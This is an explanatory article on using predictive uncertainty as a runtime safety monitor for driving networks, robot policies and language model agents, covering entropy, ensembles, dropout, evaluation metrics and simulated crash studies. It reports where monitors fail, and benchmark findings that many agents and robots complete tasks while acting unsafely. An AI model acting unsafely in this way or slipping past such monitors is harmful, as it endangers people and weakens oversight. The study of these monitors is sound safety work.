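# Predictive uncertainty as a runtime safety signal in self-driving cars, robots and language model agents

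## What is a runtime uncertainty monitor, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

Predictive uncertainty is any numerical score of how unsure a machine learning system is about its output. A runtime monitor is a component that scores a system while it acts and can interrupt it. A runtime uncertainty monitor combines the two for safety, letting the car, robot or software agent continue while its uncertainty is low and making it stop or get help when its uncertainty is high.

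An influential case for the idea came from computer vision. Kendall and Gal (2017) opened *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which the perception system of an assisted-driving car confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They argued that the system might have avoided the disaster if it had been able to assign high uncertainty to that mistake. Researchers have since tried the idea on networks that steer cars, on robot policies (programs that turn a robot's observations into its next movement), and on agents built from large language models, which call software tools and talk to users to complete a task.

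### The monitoring loop

The loop is much the same in self-driving cars, robots and language model agents, though a car runs it many times a second and a language model agent perhaps once per turn.

1. The system proposes an action. In many systems the proposal comes with a probability for each action available next; these probabilities are the action distribution.
2. The monitor computes an uncertainty score from the action distribution, or from the spread of several proposals where the system gives no probabilities.
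3. The monitor compares the score, often summed over the last few steps, with a threshold that engineers set beforehand.
4. Below the threshold the action goes ahead. Above it the monitor raises an alarm, which leads to a stop, a switch to a safer fallback or a request for help.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tests a monitor for self-driving cars in a simulator. The driving network takes a camera image and returns commands such as a steering angle. In the best-performing variant, the monitor runs several separately trained copies of the network on each image and measures how much their outputs differ. The alarm threshold comes from laps in sunny weather, the conditions the network was trained in, so snow or darkness should push the difference above it. When the monitor raises an alarm, the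 car should hand control to a human or activate another fail-safe.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tests a monitor for robot arms on tasks such as folding a rope into a pretzel shape. Each time the policy plans, the monitor samples a batch of possible short movement sequences and scores how scattered they are. It sums the scores over a sliding window and compares the total with a threshold derived from a few successful runs (ten for the real-world tasks). The full system raises an alarm only if the total exceeds the threshold and the camera images also differ from those of the successful runs. A person can then intervene, the robot can fall back on a safe behaviour, or an expert can demonstrate the task.

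The language model example is a flight-booking agent, which Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) use to motivate their framework in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*. The agent has to decide whether to finalise a reservation or ask about dates, budget and layovers. High uncertainty early in the conversation should lead it to ask questions. Once the answers and some database queries have resolved that uncertainty, it can book. Asking questions is part of the agent's job, so an alarm is far less disruptive than it is in a car at speed.

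### Entropy

The standard score for a list of possible actions is entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For actions with probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to pₙ, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit. Take an agent with four possible actions and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The favourite contributes 0.97 × 0.044, or about 0.04 bits, and each of the others 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.07, which comes to roughly 0.24 bits in all. If the four actions are equally likely, each contributes 0.25 × 2 and the entropy is 2 bits, the most that four actions allow. A distribution with all its probability on one action has an entropy of zero. A threshold of 1 bit would let the first agent act and halt the second.

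*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot planner that uses almost exactly this kind of list. A language model writes four candidate next steps, the program adds a fifth option for "not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. For example, a person might tell the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. If both stay plausible, the robot asks which one to use. It asks whenever more than one option clears a cut-off, rather than using entropy. Ren and colleagues set the cut-off by conformal prediction, a way of choosing a threshold from past cases to respect a chosen error rate.

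Real agents' action probabilities can be far more lopsided than 0.97 against 0.01. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) computed the entropy of an agent's next tool action in 53 undisturbed cases, and in 31 of them it was below 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits). With two candidate actions, entropy that low would put more than 99.8% of the probability on one of them. When the researchers injected faulty tool responses, entropy captured only a limited part of the agent's immediate reaction.

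The formula's result also doesn't depend on which action is the likely one. It gives 0.24 bits both for an agent that assigns 0.97 probability to reading a file and for one that assigns 0.97 to deleting it.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

An action distribution can be spread out for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variability that more data would not remove. If human demonstrators grasp a cup sometimes from the side and sometimes from above, a robot that imitates them will assign probability to both grasps, and either is fine. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. An example is the uncertainty of a network trained in sunshine and now driving through snow.

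The usual way to separate them is to put the same question to several models. The entropy of their averaged prediction is the total. The average of their individual entropies is the aleatoric part, and whatever remains is epistemic:

total uncertainty = aleatoric + epistemic

Suppose two models must choose between left and right. If each assigns 50% to both options, the averaged prediction has 1 bit of entropy and so does each model's own prediction. The epistemic part is the difference between these entropies, so it is zero. If one model puts all its probability on left and the other puts all of it on right, the averaged prediction is still 50–50 and has 1 bit of entropy, but each model's own prediction has zero entropy, so the whole bit is epistemic. A monitor that uses only the averaged prediction cannot distinguish these cases.

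Only the epistemic part signals unfamiliarity. A network learns its aleatoric estimate from the noise in its training examples, and nothing in that training makes the estimate rise when a scene is unfamiliar. Epistemic uncertainty can rise because models that agree where they had training data can still disagree where they had none. Kendall and Gal checked this by training a network to estimate depth on one set of photographs and testing it on an unrelated set of indoor scenes. Epistemic variance rose from 2.78 to 4.87, while aleatoric variance barely changed, from 0.485 to 0.461. The contrast was less clear when the task was labelling street scenes. On the unrelated images, the epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, but the aleatoric measure also more than doubled.

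Young (2026) proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that some epistemic uncertainty remains however much data is collected from the training distribution, but is eliminated by a single observation from outside it. For example, a driving network may learn nothing about icy roads from another million kilometres in sunny weather. Young also proved that under some training procedures, the disagreement between models shrinks to zero while epistemic uncertainty remains, so low disagreement is weaker evidence of low uncertainty than it appears.

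### How to judge a monitor

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs and 20 of them fail. The monitor raises an alarm in 18 of the failed runs and in 49 of the 980 successful ones. Its recall, the share of failures it catches, is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Its false alarm rate, the share of successful runs in which it raises an alarm, is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 18 out of 67, or about 27%. Because failures are rare, nearly three in four alarms are false even with high recall and a low false alarm rate.

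Accuracy is misleading here because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 98% of these runs. Römer and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of successful runs that trigger no alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 50% on this measure. Grewal and colleagues use a combined score that weights recall above precision, because they consider a missed failure worse than a false alarm.

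Unlike these figures, AUROC does not change with the threshold. If every failed run is paired with every successful one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the failed run has the higher alarm score. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that successful runs tend to have higher scores than failed ones.

A monitor's alarm must also come early enough to act on. As Römer and colleagues note, a monitor that raises alarms only at the last step of a run can be very accurate but useless. One that flags every run at the first step has a perfect detection time, despite its false alarms. Römer and colleagues score a correct alarm more highly the earlier it comes, and *ReAP* (2026), a more recent robot monitor, also uses a time-weighted measure as its main one. In the driving study, the alarm had to come one, two or three seconds before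 the car left the track. Three seconds is enough to avoid a failure in that simulator at 30 mph, a speed at which the car travels about 40 metres in that time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify a signal, a threshold, a required response and a deadline for every monitored condition, because an alarm is useless once it is too late to intervene safely.

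Interventions also have downsides, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends counting along with missed failures, false alarms and lead time. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes an example. The company's driverless cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check. During a power outage in San Francisco, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and a spike in requests created a backlog that added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo does not say what triggers a request, and it may not be an uncertainty score, but any monitor that triggers requests for help can lead to a similar backlog.

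Ranking risky moments correctly is different from reporting correct probabilities. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately, as discrimination and calibration. An agent is calibrated if, among the tasks where it reports 80% confidence, it succeeds on 80%. An agent that reports 99% on every task it will complete and 95% on every task it will fail ranks the tasks perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its 95% is far too high because it fails all of those tasks. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help pick out the failures. A monitor with a threshold can still use the first agent's confidence, since engineers can set the threshold at 97%, but a person who relies on "95% sure" to decide whether to trust the agent would be misled.

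### Three meanings of transfer

To say that an uncertainty monitor "transfers" from cars to robots, or from robots to language model agents, can mean any of three things.

- **The method transfers.** The same computation, say the entropy of the action distribution, can run in the new domain and gives a useful warning there.
- **The ranking transfers.** The score separates risky moments from safe ones as well in the new domain as in the old, so AUROC holds up.
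- **The threshold transfers.** Engineers can keep the same alarm value, and recall and false alarms stay roughly where they were.

An uncertainty score can be computed the same way in a new setting but no longer rank runs correctly by how likely they are to succeed. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) applies scores designed for single answers by language models to whole runs by tool-using agents, and describes the transfer as "often useful but uneven". One score averages the probability the model gave to the text of each action over the run. For the model MiniMax-M3, it reached an AUROC of 0.66 on one set of tool-use tasks but 0.33 on a set of airline customer-service tasks, where less confident runs tended to succeed more often. The second figure is rough because the airline set has only 50 tasks, but the computation was identical and the change of tasks was much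 smaller than a move from cars to chat agents.

In a new setting, a monitor can still rank failed runs above successful ones even though its old alarm threshold no longer works. Suppose successful runs score between 0.1 and 0.3 in one setting, failed runs score between 0.5 and 0.7, and the alarm is set at 0.4. If every score is 0.4 higher in a new setting, the ranking is still perfect, but the old threshold stops every run. The question of keeping the same threshold hardly arises between a car and a language model agent, because a spread of steering angles and an entropy in bits have different units. It arises mainly for smaller changes, such as a new road, a new robot task or a new version of the same model.

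### Task failure and unsafe action

It matters whether a monitor's alarm is meant to predict task failures or unsafe actions. A task failure is a run that does not achieve its goal, even if no harm occurs. An unsafe action causes or risks harm, and it can occur in a run that succeeds. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a robot benchmark, separates the two by classifying each run as a safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure.

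Robots often complete a task unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-scored simulated runs by vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn images and a written instruction into movements. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but 18–28% of their runs broke a safety rule. In a kitchen benchmark, 38–56% of successful runs broke one. A robot that knocks a salt shaker off the counter on its way to the goal is still scored as successful. Some violations are slight, since moving a neighbouring object more than five millimetres counts as one. *SafeStage* (2026), which used its own safety requirements, found that 70.84% of successful robot runs were unsafe.

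*AgentS4D* (2026) tested language model agents working with files and office tools, and judged 70.65% of completed runs unsafe. Its test cases deliberately encourage risky behaviour, so the rate does not describe ordinary office work, but it does show that completing a task is weak evidence that the agent acted safely.

Most published tests of uncertainty monitors measure task failure. Römer and colleagues count a run as failed if the robot does not finish in time. Oh and colleagues use the success-or-failure reward of an agent benchmark, as do Bouchard and Chauhan. Task failure and danger coincide most closely in driving, where a car that leaves the track has both failed at its task and endangered people. Elsewhere, a test based on task success can penalize a monitor for a useful alarm. If the monitor halts a robot just before it knocks over a salt shaker, in a run that would have reached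 its goal, the test records a false alarm.

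## How is uncertainty measured in a driving network, a robot policy and a language model agent?

Calculating entropy requires a probability for every possible action, which many of the systems that researchers want to monitor do not provide. A steering network returns a single angle, and many robot policies return a movement without a probability. A language model assigns probabilities to fragments of text rather than to whole actions, and one action may take dozens of fragments to write. Each kind of system therefore has its own uncertainty scores, and a high score means something different in each.

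### Driving networks

Networks that imitate human drivers usually treat steering as a regression problem, taking in an image and outputting one number. The same image always produces the same number, and that number doesn't show whether the image resembles the training data. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles instead collect several predictions for each image and use their spread to measure uncertainty.

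Dropout began as a training technique. It switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

1. The monitor makes many copies of the current camera image.
2. The network processes each copy with a different random selection of units switched off, and so returns a slightly different angle each time.
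3. The car steers by the mean of these angles.
4. The variance of the angles, which is their average squared distance from the mean, serves as the uncertainty score.

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) ran each image through the network 128 times with a dropout rate of 5%. Each pass in effect runs a slightly different network. Under a Bayesian interpretation, these networks are approximate samples from the range of networks that would fit the training data, so the spread of their outputs estimates epistemic uncertainty.

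A deep ensemble instead gets varied predictions by training several networks of the same design on the same data, each from different random initial weights. Suppose five such networks process an image of a sunny road and return steering angles of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees. The mean is 2 degrees and the variance is 0.004 square degrees. On a snowy road they return −4, 1, 3, 4 and 6 degrees. The mean is still 2, so the car steers as before, but the variance is now 11.6, which is 2,900 times as high.

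Michelmore and colleagues also tried steering as a classification problem. They divided the simulator's range of −25 to +25 degrees into 200 bins, each a quarter of a degree wide, and trained a network to give every bin a probability. With 128 passes, this makes three more scores available:

- **Variation ratio** is the share of passes that do not favour the most popular bin. If 96 of the 128 passes favour the same bin, it is 1 − 96/128, or 0.25.
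- **Predictive entropy** is the total uncertainty described earlier, the entropy of the averaged prediction, with dropout passes in place of separate models.
- **Mutual information** is the epistemic part of that total.

Michelmore and colleagues advise against measuring uncertainty from a single pass of the network. A single pass outputs 200 probabilities, but it can assign high probability to one bin even when the image is far from anything in the training data.

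Variance and the bin-based scores can disagree sharply, because only variance depends on how far apart the predictions are. If half of the passes put all their probability on 2 degrees and half on 2.25 degrees, the mutual information is 1 bit and the variance is about 0.016 square degrees. If the two angles are −20 and +20 degrees instead, the mutual information is still 1 bit, but the variance is 400 square degrees. Variance is the better guide for a car on a road, since a quarter of a degree hardly matters.

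Regression ensembles can also miss uncertainty when there are two good actions. Grewal and colleagues trained their steering networks to minimise squared error, as is usual. If the human drivers in the training data had passed an obstacle as often on the left as on the right, the angle with the smallest squared error would be the average of the two, which points straight at the obstacle. Every network in the ensemble would tend to learn that average, so the variance would be low. Such choices are rare in lane keeping but common in robot tasks.

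### Robot policies

Some vision-language-action models handle movement in the way a language model handles words. They cut each dimension of the movement into bins, treat each bin as a token, and compute a probability for every token. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, note that most of these models control seven dimensions: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper's opening. Token entropy is then the ordinary entropy of each token's distribution, averaged over the tokens in the action:

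u = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ

where N is the number of tokens and Hₙ is the entropy of token n.

Averaging entropy across action dimensions can hide uncertainty about a decision that depends on one dimension. If a robot's policy is certain about position and orientation but gives equal probability to opening and closing the gripper, six of the seven dimensions have zero entropy and the gripper has 1 bit. The average is 0.14 bits, although the robot may be about to drop what it is holding.

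Valle and colleagues compute three other scores from the same token probabilities. One is 1 minus the highest probability. Another is 1 minus the gap between the two highest. The third, DeepGini, is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. These scores can rank the same two situations differently. Take a token with two candidates at 0.5 each, and another with one candidate at 0.5 and five at 0.1:

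| Score | Two candidates at 0.5 | One at 0.5, five at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − highest probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 − gap between the top two | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| DeepGini | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Entropy | 1.00 bit | 2.16 bits |

The gap between the top two probabilities makes an even split between two actions look more uncertain, while DeepGini and entropy give a higher uncertainty score to one clear favourite with many unlikely alternatives. Which ranking is more useful depends on which case is more worrying.

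Many newer robot policies have no such tokens for the final movement. Diffusion policies start from random noise and refine it step by step into a sequence of movements. Flow-matching policies also turn noise into movements, by following a learned direction at each point. Engineers can draw many movement sequences from either kind of policy, but they cannot directly read the probability of any one sequence. Valle and colleagues instead use token probabilities from a stage of the model before diffusion, so their score describes an intermediate output that the diffusion stage still has to turn into a movement.

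They also propose scores that need no probabilities. The simplest is the average change in the command from one moment to the next, on the assumption that an uncertain policy will switch between competing actions. A robot moving quickly and purposefully also produces large changes, so a second version measures changes in the rate of change. These scores take little compute, but they can detect uncertainty only after it affects the commands.

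Römer and colleagues estimate entropy from samples instead. Their policies plan in chunks of 8 or 16 future steps, and their score, action-chunk entropy, works as follows:

1. From the current camera images, the policy generates a batch of B possible chunks. B ranges from 30 to 256, depending on the task.
2. For each future step, the monitor collects the B predicted positions of the gripper.
3. It divides the space around these positions into cells. The width of a cell in each dimension is a fixed fraction of the range of movement in that dimension during earlier successful runs.
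4. It counts the positions in each cell and divides by B, which gives a probability for each cell.
5. It computes the entropy of these probabilities and adds up the entropies of all the steps in the chunk.

In symbols, if n_c of the B positions for a step fall in cell c, then

p_c = n_c / B

entropy of the step = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

and the score is the sum over the chunk's steps. Römer and colleagues treat the steps separately because the number of cells for a whole chunk would grow exponentially with its length, and no practical batch could fill them. They use gripper positions rather than joint angles so that the score reflects doubt about where to go. Adding the gripper's orientation did not improve it.

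Entropy can measure a policy's uncertainty better than variance when there is more than one good route around an obstacle. Suppose a gripper can pass 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right of a box, and half of the sampled chunks take each route. At the step alongside the box, the variance of the sideways position is 100 square centimetres. If the samples for each route fall in a single cell, the entropy is 1 bit. Suppose another policy has no definite route and its samples are spread evenly across a strip 8 cm wide. The variance is about 5.3 square centimetres, but with cells 1 cm wide the samples fill eight cells and the entropy is 3 bits. The policy with two sound routes therefore has about 19 times the variance of the policy with no definite route, even though its entropy is 2 bits lower.

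An even choice between two separate routes adds exactly one bit of entropy, however far apart the routes are and however much the samples scatter within each one. For example, if the samples for each route have an entropy of 2 bits on their own, an equal mix of the two has 3 bits.

Summing over the chunk counts the same decision repeatedly, so if the left and right routes are separate for all eight steps, a single choice between them contributes 8 bits. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because it comes from variety in the human demonstrations, and Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not separate it from epistemic uncertainty. Highly varied demonstrations can raise the scores of successful runs and therefore the alarm threshold, which may cause the monitor to miss failures.

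Another method, STAC, which Römer and colleagues use as a baseline, measures how much two consecutive plans differ over the steps they share. In the obstacle example, though, the plans made just before the robot commits to a side include both routes, and those made just after include only one. STAC therefore tends to register high uncertainty when the robot makes an ordinary decision.

### Language model agents

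A language model agent writes its actions as text, such as a message to the user or a call to a booking tool with a date and a flight number. The model produces this text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and computes a probability for each. Bouchard and Chauhan start from sequence probability, which multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the action:

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

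They leave out any reasoning that the model writes before the action. Even so, sequence probability falls as the action gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token action scores 0.36 and a 100-token action scores 0.006. Length normalisation corrects this by taking the L-th root of the product, where L is the number of tokens, so both actions score 0.95.

Normalising for length dilutes a single doubtful token. If 19 tokens of a 20-token booking call have a probability of 0.999 and the date token has 0.3, the normalised score is 0.94. An action with mild doubt throughout would score almost the same, yet the agent making the booking may well be about to book the wrong day.

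Bouchard and Chauhan also use an entropy score. For each token, they take the five most probable candidates, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the entropy. They divide this by the maximum possible entropy for five candidates and subtract the result from 1, so higher values mean more confidence. They then average the values over the tokens in the action.

#### From turns to runs

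Each of these scores describes one turn, but an agent may take dozens of turns to complete a task. Suppose its confidence over four turns is 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.97. The whole task could be scored by the mean (0.885), the minimum (0.60), or the first or last turn alone. The minimum is the right choice if the third turn is an irreversible payment, but it is misleading if that turn is a clumsily phrased greeting.

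Oh and colleagues calculate the uncertainty of a whole run by adding the uncertainty of the user's opening request to the uncertainty at each turn, because the entropies of successive events add up. The uncertainty of the most uncertain turn, or a weighted average across turns, can never exceed this sum, so they treat these two common measures as lower bounds on it. But the sum grows with every turn, so a long, routine run can have a higher total than a short, reckless one. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a score that rises with length may appear to predict failure only because longer runs tend to fail more often. Scoring a run by its least confident turn doesn't fully avoid this problem, since a run with more turns is more likely to include one with low confidence.

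No rule for combining scores is clearly best. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, changing the rule could turn a useful score into one that ranked runs backwards. Engineers working on cars and robots must also choose how to combine scores across time steps. Grewal and colleagues take the highest score in each short window, while Römer and colleagues sum the scores over a sliding window.

Oh and colleagues also include in their total the uncertainty of responses from users and tools, which the agent's token probabilities do not cover. For example, a flight database may return stale prices even if the agent was confident in its query. Oh and colleagues see no straightforward way to estimate this part, and Bouchard and Chauhan leave it out.

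#### Agreement between runs

Where token probabilities are unavailable, engineers can run the agent several times on the same task and measure how much the runs agree. Bouchard and Chauhan compare one reference run, in which the model always picks its most probable token, with three further runs that include some randomness. They try several definitions of agreement:

- whether the final messages contradict each other, as judged by a separate language model trained to detect contradictions
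- whether the runs begin with the same type of action
- how far the sets of action types overlap
- how many edits would turn one sequence of action types into the other
- whether another language model, after reading both transcripts, judges that they reached the same outcome

For the overlap score, suppose the reference run looks up a customer, searches for flights and makes a booking. If another run does all of this and also cancels an old booking, the two share three of four action types, so the overlap is 0.75. The score ignores the details of each action, so two runs that book flights on different days would overlap perfectly. The judge can catch such differences, but it also makes errors. When Bouchard and Chauhan checked it against the final state of the database for 1,365 pairs of runs, 88% of the pairs it labelled equivalent were equivalent, and it identified 93% of all equivalent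 pairs.

The simulated user in these tests also gave new responses in each run, so disagreement between runs does not always come from the agent, and the scores measure how much the whole conversation varies.

#### Self-assessment

The model can also rate its own work. In one version, it receives the transcript up to its final action and answers whether the run succeeded, and the score is the probability it assigns to the token "True". In another, it writes "yes" or "no" and the probability that this answer is right. "Yes, 0.9" becomes a confidence of 0.9 that the run succeeded, and "No, 0.8" becomes 0.2.

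Unlike token probabilities, which describe the choice of words, a model's self-assessment covers the whole task. However, there is no strong theoretical reason to trust it. Lin and colleagues point out that models tend to report high, round numbers and that they generate a statement of confidence in much the same way as any other text. The number may not reflect the computation that produced the action.

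#### Different words, same action

Token probabilities, unlike steering angles, also have the problem that different strings can express the same action. For example, an agent could ask "Which day would you like to fly?" or "What date do you want to travel?" If the model writes each with probability 0.5, the entropy over strings is 1 bit even though the action is certain.

Variation in wording can add far more entropy than uncertainty about which action to take. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of asking for the date, in any of eight equally likely wordings, and a 10% chance of booking immediately with one fixed tool call. The entropy over the two actions is 0.47 bits. The choice of wording adds 0.9 × 3, or 2.7 bits, which brings the entropy over strings to about 3.2 bits. An agent split evenly between a command that archives a file and one that deletes it would have an entropy of only 1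 bit over strings, even though its action is more uncertain.

Semantic entropy largely solves this problem for answers to questions. The method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" fall into one group, so their different wording does not add to the entropy. Actions are harder to group because, as Lin and colleagues explain, their wording does not determine whether they are equivalent. Database queries that look quite different may return the same rows, while identical calls to an online service may have different effects if something changed in between. Whether two clicks in a browser are equivalent depends on what the user wanted. A monitor would need a rule for equivalence that fits the task, which a general-purpose model for comparing sentences does not provide.

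#### One model, no disagreement

Splitting uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts is also harder for a language model agent than for a driving network. The split relies on disagreement between several models, but a deployed language model is a single model. If engineers apply the formula anyway, the epistemic part is always zero, and all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric, including any that comes from missing knowledge. Lin and colleagues argue that the distinction matters in practice, because an agent should ask the user when a request is ambiguous and run a search when a fact is missing.

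Researchers have tried substitutes, such as ensembles whose members differ only in a small set of added parameters. They have also trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations, and some of these can distinguish questions that nobody could answer from questions that a larger model could answer. So the activations contain information about the source of the uncertainty, and the output probabilities lack this information. Neither approach covers uncertainty that comes from tools or the environment.

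### Why the scores have no common scale

The scores come in different units, and even two entropies measured in bits may not be comparable, because entropy depends on how engineers divide up the possible actions.

Suppose a policy's steering angle is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 8 degrees. With bins half a degree wide, the probability is spread over 16 bins and the entropy is 4 bits. Bins of a quarter of a degree give 32 bins and 5 bits of entropy, and bins of an eighth give 6. The policy is the same each time. More generally, for a smooth distribution and narrow bins of width w,

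H ≈ h − log₂ w

where h depends on the shape of the distribution and not on the bins. Halving w adds 1 to the entropy. In three dimensions, halving the width of the cells in each direction adds about 3 bits per step, or 48 bits over a 16-step chunk.

Narrower cells do not raise every score by the same amount, so engineers cannot compensate simply by raising the threshold. In the obstacle example, where each route is tight enough to fit in one cell, the choice between left and right has an entropy of 1 bit whether the cells are 1 cm or 8 cm wide. The entropy of the aimless scatter over 8 cm falls from 3 bits with 1 cm cells to zero with 8 cm cells, because a single wide cell can hold all of it. The scatter therefore scores higher than the left-right choice with the narrow cells and lower with the wide ones. Cell width determines how different two movements must be to count as different decisions,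 so engineers have to choose it with the task in mind.

The number of samples also limits the score. A batch of B samples can occupy at most B cells, so the entropy of a step cannot exceed log₂ B bits. The score therefore cannot exceed 40 bits in Römer and colleagues' block-sorting task, which uses 32 samples and 8 steps, or 128 bits in their task of pushing a T-shaped block, which uses 256 samples and 16 steps.

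Dividing an entropy by its maximum gives a number between 0 and 1, but these numbers are not comparable between systems with different numbers of options. An even choice between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit, which is 0.43 of the maximum for a list of five tokens and 0.13 of the maximum for the 200 steering bins. Mutual information depends less on the number of bins. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual passes. Halving the bin width raises both terms by about one bit, provided that each pass gives a smooth distribution over many bins, so their difference barely changes.

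In language model agents, entropy similarly depends on the list of tools rather than on bins. If developers split one search tool into two interchangeable ones and the agent uses them equally often, every decision to search gains one bit of entropy.

Variance has arbitrary features too. Michelmore and colleagues' formula adds a constant, which represents noise in the data, to the spread of the predictions. With their settings it is about 305, so a threshold that suits the full formula would never trigger on the spread alone. The constant doesn't affect how images rank because it is the same for every image.

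### Computation and access

Repeated predictions are practical for small driving networks. On an ordinary processor, Grewal and colleagues' ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image and an ensemble of 50 took 17.7. Monte Carlo dropout took 13.6 milliseconds with 32 passes and 46.9 with 128. Dropout used less memory, 635 MB against 1.37 GB for the ensemble of 50, because it stores only one network. Michelmore and colleagues used 128 passes on a desktop computer and kept up with a simulator that sent about six images per second.

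An ensemble needs no change to the network's design, but engineers must train every copy. Monte Carlo dropout needs dropout layers, which Grewal and colleagues had to add to their networks before retraining them. With dropout rates above 40%, those networks could not complete a lap.

The computation needed to measure a robot's uncertainty depends on its policy. A diffusion policy that samples 256 action chunks and refines each one 100 times makes 25,600 evaluations per plan. A powerful graphics card can process the batch in parallel, but Römer and colleagues caution that a mobile robot with limited hardware may struggle to do so.

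With language models, access is often the bigger obstacle. Token probabilities cost nothing extra when the provider supplies them, but Oh and colleagues note that most frontier models don't supply them consistently. Measuring agreement between runs works with any model but multiplies the cost of the task. In Bouchard and Chauhan's setup, the judge that compared transcripts added $0.002 per task, which was negligible next to the cost of the three extra runs.

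| Score | Access needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | The network itself, trained with dropout layers | Tens to hundreds of passes per image |
| Deep ensemble | Training data and code | One training run and one pass per image for each added copy |
| Token probability or entropy | Probabilities of the output tokens | Almost none |
| Action-chunk entropy | Ability to sample the policy repeatedly | 30–256 movement sequences per plan |
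| Agreement between runs | Outputs only, and a safe place to repeat the task | Several complete runs |
| Self-assessment | Outputs only, or token probabilities for the "True" version | One more call to the model |

Timing also limits which measures a runtime monitor can use. A car or robot can compute its score before the next movement, but Bouchard and Chauhan computed their scores for language model agents from finished runs. During a run, the last turn's confidence is not yet available, and a monitor cannot book a real flight three times to check whether the results agree. It could prompt the agent to assess itself partway through, or hold the conversation fixed and resample only the next action. Bouchard and Chauhan tried this resampling with one model on the airline tasks and found that it ranked runs only modestly well. They suggest that complete runs carry more information because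 they include the consequences of each action.

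## Does uncertainty warn of driving failures?

Researchers have compared uncertainty scores with simulated crashes since at least 2018. For small networks that only keep a car in its lane, the best scores warn of nearly every failure. There is less evidence on physical cars and on the larger planners that handle traffic, and it is less encouraging.

### Early tests on simulated crashes

Michelmore and colleagues let their 200-bin steering network drive around a track in the Udacity simulator, at about 15 mph, until it crashed. They then compared its uncertainty a few seconds before each crash with that a few seconds before ordinary driving. Mutual information, the epistemic part of the total uncertainty, was the best indicator, and a crash was most likely about three seconds after a high value. At that three-second interval, a threshold of 0.501 caught 73% of the crashes but also flagged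 28% of the ordinary moments.

That false positive rate is too high for a usable alarm. At six images per second, one or two would exceed the threshold every second during uneventful driving.

The timing of the warnings is also hard to interpret. In the first five crashes, mutual information first crossed the threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact and peaked between 1.2 and 5.2 seconds before. If more than a quarter of ordinary moments are above the threshold, a crossing in any seven-second stretch is unsurprising. Michelmore and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same crashes they used to report its performance, and they describe their results as preliminary.

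They ran a second test on 200 single images. For each one, they drew a straight line at the angle the network had chosen, representing about three seconds of travel, and labelled the angle unsafe if the line left the road. Mutual information separated safe from unsafe angles with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the variance of their regression network.

### Hundreds of failures on a simulated track

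Grewal and colleagues used the same simulator but studied far more failures. Cars left the track 265 times in just over 70 recorded runs. Their networks used Nvidia's DAVE-2 design and had learned from about 32,000 images of sunny driving. Some failures happened in severe conditions such as fog at night, and others in milder rain, fog or snow. The rest happened in sunshine, with networks that earlier researchers had deliberately trained badly.

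Grewal and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to the uncertainty scores from sunny laps. They set each threshold at the value that only a small share of scores, such as one in a thousand, should exceed. They then checked for an alarm one, two or three seconds before each failure. Ensembles had F3 scores of 90 to 94 out of 100, averaged over all conditions and warning times, and Monte Carlo dropout had 73 to 76.

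F3 combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R)

The F3 score is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall in which recall counts nine times as much. A monitor can therefore score well even when most of its alarms are false. In severe weather, the five-network ensemble caught every failure, but only 42% of its alarms were correct, or about 138 false alarms for every 100 correct ones. These figures give an F3 score of about 88 out of 100 (the published score is 87). A monitor that raised no false alarms but missed 13% of failures would score about the same. If precision and recall had equal weight, the ensemble's score would drop to 59.

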